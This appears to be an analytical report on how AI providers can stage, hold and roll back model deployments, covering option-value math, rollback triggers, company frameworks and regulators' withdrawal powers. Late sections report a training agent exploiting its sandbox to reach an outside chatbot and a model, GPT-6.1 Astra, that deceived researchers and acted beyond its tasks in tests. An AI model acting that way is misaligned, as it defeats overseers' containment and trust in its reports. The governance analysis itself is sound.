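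Some contractors also had to choose between moving fully to a competitor and dismantling their Claude systems in a way that would let them return quickly if the Pentagon changed its mind. The second option cost more but made sense while the courts might still overturn the ban. A quick return became less likely in September, when an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

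Dependence on AI in general may have grown even as the Pentagon's dependence on Claude fell. One official told Vincent that staff had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. This rule ensures that the team uses AI, but it isn't evidence that the team depends on AI, because the staff might do the work equally well without it. They could become dependent after following the rule for several years.

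Customers depend less on a provider when they can take their data and instructions with them. Wu cites Barbara Engels, who argued in 2016 that people who can't move their data become locked into a platform and lose bargaining power when its prices or services change. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November and told customers to move their prompts into their own software. Customers who already kept their prompts in their own software had nothing to move, but they would still have to retest them with any new model, because instructions written for one model may work poorly with another.

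Regular practice without AI could preserve skills, but the colonoscopy studies don't show how much practice people need. The Polish doctors continued to perform some examinations without the software, and their detection rate still fell. The Norwegian doctors went back to working without it entirely and showed no clear loss. A hospital that switches the software off to preserve doctors' skills may also miss some polyps, because the inexperienced doctors in Norway found polyps in about 8 more patients per 100 when they had it.

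## What to settle before each step up

A hospital that sometimes switches off its detection software to preserve its doctors' skills gives up a small benefit to keep an option open. Economists worked out in the 1970s when this is worthwhile, and their reasoning explains why a provider needs stronger evidence before taking a step it can't reverse.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop or preserve land. People can still develop preserved land later, but they can't bring back a wilderness after building on it. If they will know more in a few years about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has extra value because they can act on what they learn. Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result the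 same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warning that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose irreversible projects too often.

Economists now call this extra value "option value" or "quasi-option value". It depends on learning something during the wait, so a developer who postpones publishing a model's weights for six months without studying the model gains hardly anything. Waiting can also close off other options, for example if a rival publishes a similar model first.

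David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much often depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised them to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. A hosted model gradually becomes harder to withdraw as users come to depend on it, while publishing a model's weights can make its release hard to reverse within a day.

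### A break-even example

Suppose a provider is considering a deployment that will last 12 months. A sound model would yield 1 unit of benefit a month. A defective one would yield no benefit and do 30 units of harm a month until the provider withdrew it. The provider can't tell beforehand which kind it has, but it estimates the probability of a defect as *p*.

Let *m* be the number of months from release to withdrawal, including the time it takes to notice the defect. The expected benefit is then 12(1 − *p*) and the expected harm is 30*mp*. The deployment breaks even when these are equal:

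12(1 − *p*) = 30*mp*

12 = *p*(12 + 30*m*)

*p* = 12 / (12 + 30*m*)

| Withdrawal | Harm from a defective model | Break-even probability of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 30 units | 28.6% |
| After 6 months, because of dependence | 180 units | 6.25% |
| Never | 360 units | 3.2% |

A provider that can withdraw the model within a month could go ahead even if it thought the chance of a defect was 25 percent. If it planned to publish the weights, it would have to put that chance at about 3 percent or less.

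The percentages depend on invented numbers, but withdrawing sooner raises the break-even probability whenever harm builds up over time. Each row of the next table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | 1 month | 6 months | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 28.6% | 6.25% | 3.2% |
| Harm of 10 units a month | 54.5% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Harm of 100 units a month | 10.7% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| A defect leaves 30 further units of harm to repair | 16.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
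| Deployment lasts five years | 66.7% | 25.0% | 3.2% |

The fourth row adds a residual effect, such as wrong entries in clients' ledgers. A quick withdrawal then loses much of its advantage, because the provider pays for the repairs however fast it acts. In the last row, a sound model has five years to produce benefits, while an early withdrawal still limits the harm from a defective one. With published weights, the benefit and the harm both grow with time, so the break-even probability stays at 3.2 percent.

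The example also shows option value. At a defect probability of 2 percent, publishing the weights immediately would yield 11.76 units of expected benefit and 7.2 of expected harm, a net gain of 4.56. The developer could instead host the model for a month and publish the weights only if no defect appeared. If a month of use would reveal any defect, the expected harm would fall to 0.6 units and the net gain would rise to 11.16. Publishing immediately would therefore be better than doing nothing, but worse than hosting the model for a month first.

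This comparison leaves out benefits that only published weights can provide, such as research on the model's internal workings. Hosting the model first would delay those benefits by one month. They would have to be worth about 6.7 units a month, nearly seven times the model's ordinary benefit, to outweigh the 6.6 units that the delay saves. If a month of hosting revealed only half of all defects, the benefits would still have to be worth about 3.4 units a month.

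The example also leaves out sudden harm. If a defective model did all 360 units of harm on its first day, a rollback would come too late, and hosting a model would require evidence as strong as publishing its weights does. And the example adds everyone's gains and losses together, although the people a defect harms may not be the ones who benefit from the model.

The estimate of *p* is the weakest part of the calculation. No current test can reliably distinguish a 3 percent chance of a serious defect from a 6 percent chance. Engineers in other industries support such judgments with safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to prepare safety documentation before continuing an advanced reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety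 cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complicated behavior can emerge at each level of capability. Since providers can't estimate *p* precisely, they may do better to reduce *m*, which they can measure.

### How long to hold at each level

A longer hold gives the provider more time to find defects, but it also gives users more time to become dependent. Suppose the chance of a defect is 10 percent and the provider holds the model at 5 percent of traffic. Suppose also that a fifth of possible defects would appear only with more users, and that each month of holding reveals half of the others that remain. The share still hidden after *t* months is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ᵗ.

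Meanwhile, users build routines around the model. Withdrawal would take one month at first, and each month of the hold adds another half month. The table gives the expected harm, in units, from a full release after the hold. The third column accounts for this growing dependence. The fourth is for a provider that can still withdraw the model within a month, and the last is for one that publishes the weights.

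| Months held | Defects still hidden | Dependence grows | Withdrawal stays at 1 month | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 36.0 |
| 1 | 60% | 2.70 | 1.80 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.40 | 1.20 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 30% | 2.25 | 0.90 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.25 | 0.75 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 21% | 2.55 | 0.64 | 7.7 |

If dependence grows, holding reduces the expected harm for three months, makes no difference in the fourth and increases it after that. Another month helps only if the share of defects still hidden shrinks by a larger factor than the withdrawal time grows. In the first month, the hidden share falls to 0.6 times its earlier value and the withdrawal time grows to 1.5 times its earlier value. The product is 0.9, so the expected harm falls. In the fifth month, the factors are 0.9 and 1.17. Their product is 1.05, so the expected harm rises.

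Holding also delays the model's benefits, which loses an average of about 0.86 units a month. When dependence grows, the first month of holding prevents only 0.3 units of harm, so on these numbers the provider should not hold at all. If withdrawal still takes one month, the first month of holding is worth the delay because it prevents 1.2 units, but the second is not because it prevents only 0.6. A developer that plans to publish the weights should hold for about five months, because the first month prevents 14.4 units of harm and the fifth still prevents 0.9.

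The developer could reasonably publish somewhat earlier if it had to. After three months, a model with no visible defect still has a 3 in 93, or 3.2 percent, chance of being defective. This is the break-even probability for published weights, so publishing before three months would be expected to do more harm than good.

The third column is probably too pessimistic about small stages. If only 5 percent of users have the model, their dependence on it shouldn't greatly slow its withdrawal from everyone who joins later. The column's assumption is more realistic when the rollout is held at half of all traffic. At that level, a provider has good reason to find most of the faults quickly, or to have found them already.

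### How large a step to take

A provider can also limit the damage by taking smaller steps. Suppose it checks *n* conversations at one level and finds no case of some harmful fault. The fault may still exist at a low rate *r*, and the chance of seeing no case is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*n*, so the provider can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is lower than that. If the next stage has *k* times as many conversations, the expected number of cases could still be as high as:

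(3/*n*) × *kn* = 3*k*

The size of the first stage cancels out. A provider that goes from 5 percent of traffic to all of it multiplies its traffic by *k* = 20, so even if the first stage had no cases, it should be prepared for about 60 over the next period of the same length. If it only doubles the traffic, as a new reactor doubles its power between tests at 25 and 50 percent, it should be prepared for six.

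The provider can then decide how many cases it could tolerate. Sixty long-winded replies hardly matter, but 60 deleted databases would be serious. For a fault that could kill many people, even one case is too many, so the provider needs evidence from tests before anyone uses the model. The calculation also assumes that someone checks every conversation and recognizes the fault, which OpenAI's staff did not do in the GPT-4o trial.

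When a provider gives a model a new power, it has to start from scratch in gathering evidence about how the model uses it, even if the number of users stays the same. A million harmless conversations are weak evidence of what the model will do once it can delete files.

### Keeping an alternative in use

Dependence grows more slowly if some users or staff regularly work without the new model. A provider could keep a tenth of its users on the fallback version all year, perhaps rotating them so that nobody misses the improvements for long. In the break-even example, this gives up at most about 1.1 units of benefit if the chance of a defect is 5 percent. Letting the withdrawal time grow from one month to six would add 7.5 units of expected harm, so the arrangement would be worthwhile even if it prevented only a sixth of that increase.

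Keeping some users on the old version also lets the provider know that its fallback still works, because people use it every day. The provider can compare these users with users of the new model if someone suspects months later that the new model is causing harm. But the old version takes up computing capacity, and the provider has to keep fixing its faults.

Customers can protect themselves in a similar way by doing some of their work with a second supplier's model. The Pentagon had not done this on its classified networks before it had to replace Claude.

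### Preparing the way back

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) offers the most detailed plan for withdrawing a hosted model. It addresses catastrophic risks, but most of its advice also applies to smaller faults. It excludes models with public weights because a developer could hardly enforce any restriction on them.

#### Written triggers

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers decide beforehand which findings will lead to a restriction. In one of their examples, a developer learns that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to approved customers whose safety depends on the model, and returns everyone else to the previous generation.

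A useful trigger specifies a measurement, a limit, a time period and the level the provider will return to. Suppose the provider of a bookkeeping assistant checks 2,000 ledger entries a day and normally finds four errors. It could agree to withdraw the assistant's power to make entries whenever it finds more than ten errors in a day. If errors occur independently, the daily count would exceed this limit by chance about once a year. A fault that raised the error rate to 2 percent would produce about 40 errors a day and almost certainly exceed the limit on the first day. A smaller fault that raised the average to ten errors a day would typically take two or three days to exceed it.

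If the provider lowered the limit to eight, it would usually catch the smaller fault within two days but have about eight false alarms a year. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who get too many alerts may stop taking them seriously. They also want people to be able to step down even when no written limit has been reached, since nobody can list every possible fault in advance.

Some triggers should be events outside the provider's own systems. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which one company's weights leak and people use the leaked model to defeat the filters on another company's hosted model. The second company has to withdraw its model completely, although that model has not changed.

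#### A tested fallback version

The provider should put the fallback version through every test that led it to reject the new one. It should also add tests for faults it has discovered since that fallback version came out. O'Brien and colleagues note that a provider may have to withdraw several versions at once if it isn't clear that going back will solve the problem.

For customers that can't tolerate an interruption, such as emergency services, the fallback could be ordinary software or human operators. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers and these customers plan the fallback together and write it into their contracts. A customer that has agreed to a possible withdrawal is more likely to have prepared for it.

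#### Rehearsal

Reactor crews measure how fast their control rods move while the reactor is still at low power. A provider could run a similar test by moving 5 percent of its traffic back to the fallback version on an ordinary working day. This would show how long the switch takes and whether the old version still works with the current tools and stored conversations. It wouldn't fully test capacity, because spare machines may be able to handle 5 percent of traffic but not all of it.

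The provider can also time the restoration during the rehearsal and use the result to estimate *m*. Without a rehearsal, a provider may plan for a withdrawal within hours and discover during an emergency that it needs a week. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that staff training cover the most likely or most damaging incidents and include procedures for unfamiliar ones.

#### Staged withdrawal

A provider rarely has to choose between leaving a model alone and removing it entirely. O'Brien and colleagues divide the possible corrections into five kinds:

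- It can block certain users, or admit only approved ones.
- It can limit how often people use the model.
- It can remove a feature or filter certain answers.
- It can forbid certain uses, or stop the model from operating other software.
- It can shut the model down.

The provider of a faulty bookkeeping assistant could immediately stop it from making entries but still let users ask it questions. This would prevent most of the harm and disrupt work less than a full withdrawal, so the provider should be willing to do it on weaker evidence. If the fault turned out to be wider, the provider could then move everyone to the fallback version.

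Partial corrections matter more as dependence grows. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. The researchers expect companies to hesitate more when a shutdown would break customers' applications and could drive those customers to a competitor.

#### A named person with authority

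Someone has to be able to order the step down at any hour, and everyone involved should know who that is. O'Brien and colleagues leave it to companies to decide how to divide this authority. Their examples include Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to halt production, and Amazon, where customer service staff can withdraw a product from sale after reports of defects.

Resuming can require more agreement than stopping. When a participant in a vaccine trial falls ill, the company or an independent safety board can pause the trial, but regulators review the decision to restart it. The Susquehanna plant's operator could likewise reduce power on its own authority but had to send evidence to the regulator before raising it again. A rule like this lets a provider's staff roll back a model on a suspicion. This is sensible because losing a better model for a few days may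 do far less harm than rolling back too late. However, if permission to resume takes months, staff may become reluctant to stop.

### What companies have promised

The companies' published policies contain more rules about when to hold a release than about how to reverse one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. For each approval, the company records why it considers the risk acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning. These conditions could serve as triggers if OpenAI attached a definite action to each.

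The framework also summarizes an incident response plan. The summary covers detecting, investigating, reporting and containing incidents. It does not mention a rollback or a fallback version, though the plan itself may cover both. The framework concerns severe harm, such as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. None of the faults behind OpenAI's known rollbacks was shown to be nearly that serious, so a company could follow such a framework fully and still be unprepared for an ordinary rollback.

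Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Giving this authority to groups seems reasonable for approving a release, when there is time to deliberate. But a company also needs one person who can act in an emergency at night without waiting for approval, and explain the decision afterwards.

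GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, promised to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. It also reports that Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has sections on risk reports and their external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Competitors can make a company less willing to pause, because pausing costs more when customers can get a similar model elsewhere.

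### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI published a fuller account of its controls on 18 November 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The move to internal deployment is a large step because the model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code.

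OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that tracks research jobs, such as training runs and evaluations, and can stop them. After a halt order, the model's output in these jobs should stop within 35 seconds. When a job requests another run of the model, the system checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if that permission has been canceled. The delay arises because computers store these permissions briefly before checking them again. If Control Room itself fails, the jobs stop too.

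Customers' use of ChatGPT doesn't run through this system. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that OpenAI has separate ways to take its public services offline. The 35-second figure is therefore no evidence that OpenAI could roll back ChatGPT much faster than in April 2025. Unlike stopping a research job, rolling back ChatGPT requires another model to take over for its users. Halting research is like an emergency reactor shutdown, while a rollback is like returning the reactor to a lower power at which the plant keeps producing electricity.

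Even in research, the halt is only the last part of an incident. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a fault in its isolated environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the job. Thirty-five seconds is about 0.4 percent of those two and a half hours. If staff spent most of them deciding what to do, a written rule for when to stop would have helped more than a faster way to stop. OpenAI has since set its systems to stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet.

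### The decision to hold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that, in tests, the model did not always follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

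This was a hold, since no customer had the model yet. Users kept GPT-6 Astra and only missed out on an improvement. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned release because of test results, which it failed to do with the GPT-4o update. It is much weaker evidence of what the company would do about a similar fault in a model that hundreds of millions of people already used.

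A developer that holds a rollout also needs to decide what evidence would justify trying again. Fazl Barez, a researcher at the University of Oxford, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not remove the underlying problem. Exelon had a similar problem at Quad Cities, where it repaired the broken part of the steam dryer and the dryer then failed somewhere else. The developer therefore needs tests that it has not used in training.

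Barez also argued that such decisions shouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process alone. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for enforceable rules led by governments. OpenAI set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, ran the tests and judged the results, so it could have decided differently.

### Who else can order a withdrawal

The European Commission has the clearest power to make a company withdraw a general-purpose AI model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

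The Commission is unlikely to act nearly as fast as a company can roll back a model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding instead of requiring a withdrawal. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply with the act. The act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though lawyers dispute how far this exemption extends. A company therefore needs its own triggers for the first hours and days of an incident.

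The Commission's power covers the European market, so a provider could comply by blocking users there while serving everyone else. OpenAI did this on a smaller scale in 2023, when it blocked users in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. O'Brien and colleagues cite the block as an example of a deployment correction.

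The United States has no general power to recall AI models, although O'Brien and colleagues mention that witnesses discussed the idea at a Senate hearing in 2023. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but its law doesn't let the state order a withdrawal. The federal government can sometimes get a model withdrawn by other means, as it did with its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Because the government improvises these measures, companies and their users can't rehearse well for them.

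If a model's weights have been published, a withdrawal order could still make the developer delete its official copy and stop distributing the model in Europe. Authorities could also act against companies that sell services built on the model, because those companies have addresses and customers. This might end much of the commercial use, but the developer could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

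People who modify a model are also harder to reach. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they generally become its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and hardly any fine-tuning comes close. An order also wouldn't help a developer find the copies that remain after a withdrawal, as copies of Microsoft's models did.

The threat of a fine may be more useful before a developer publishes a model's weights, when it can still decide to wait. After that, a regulator can mainly restrict the services that run the model. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data through its chatbot. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, and anyone in Italy who had downloaded them could keep using the model.
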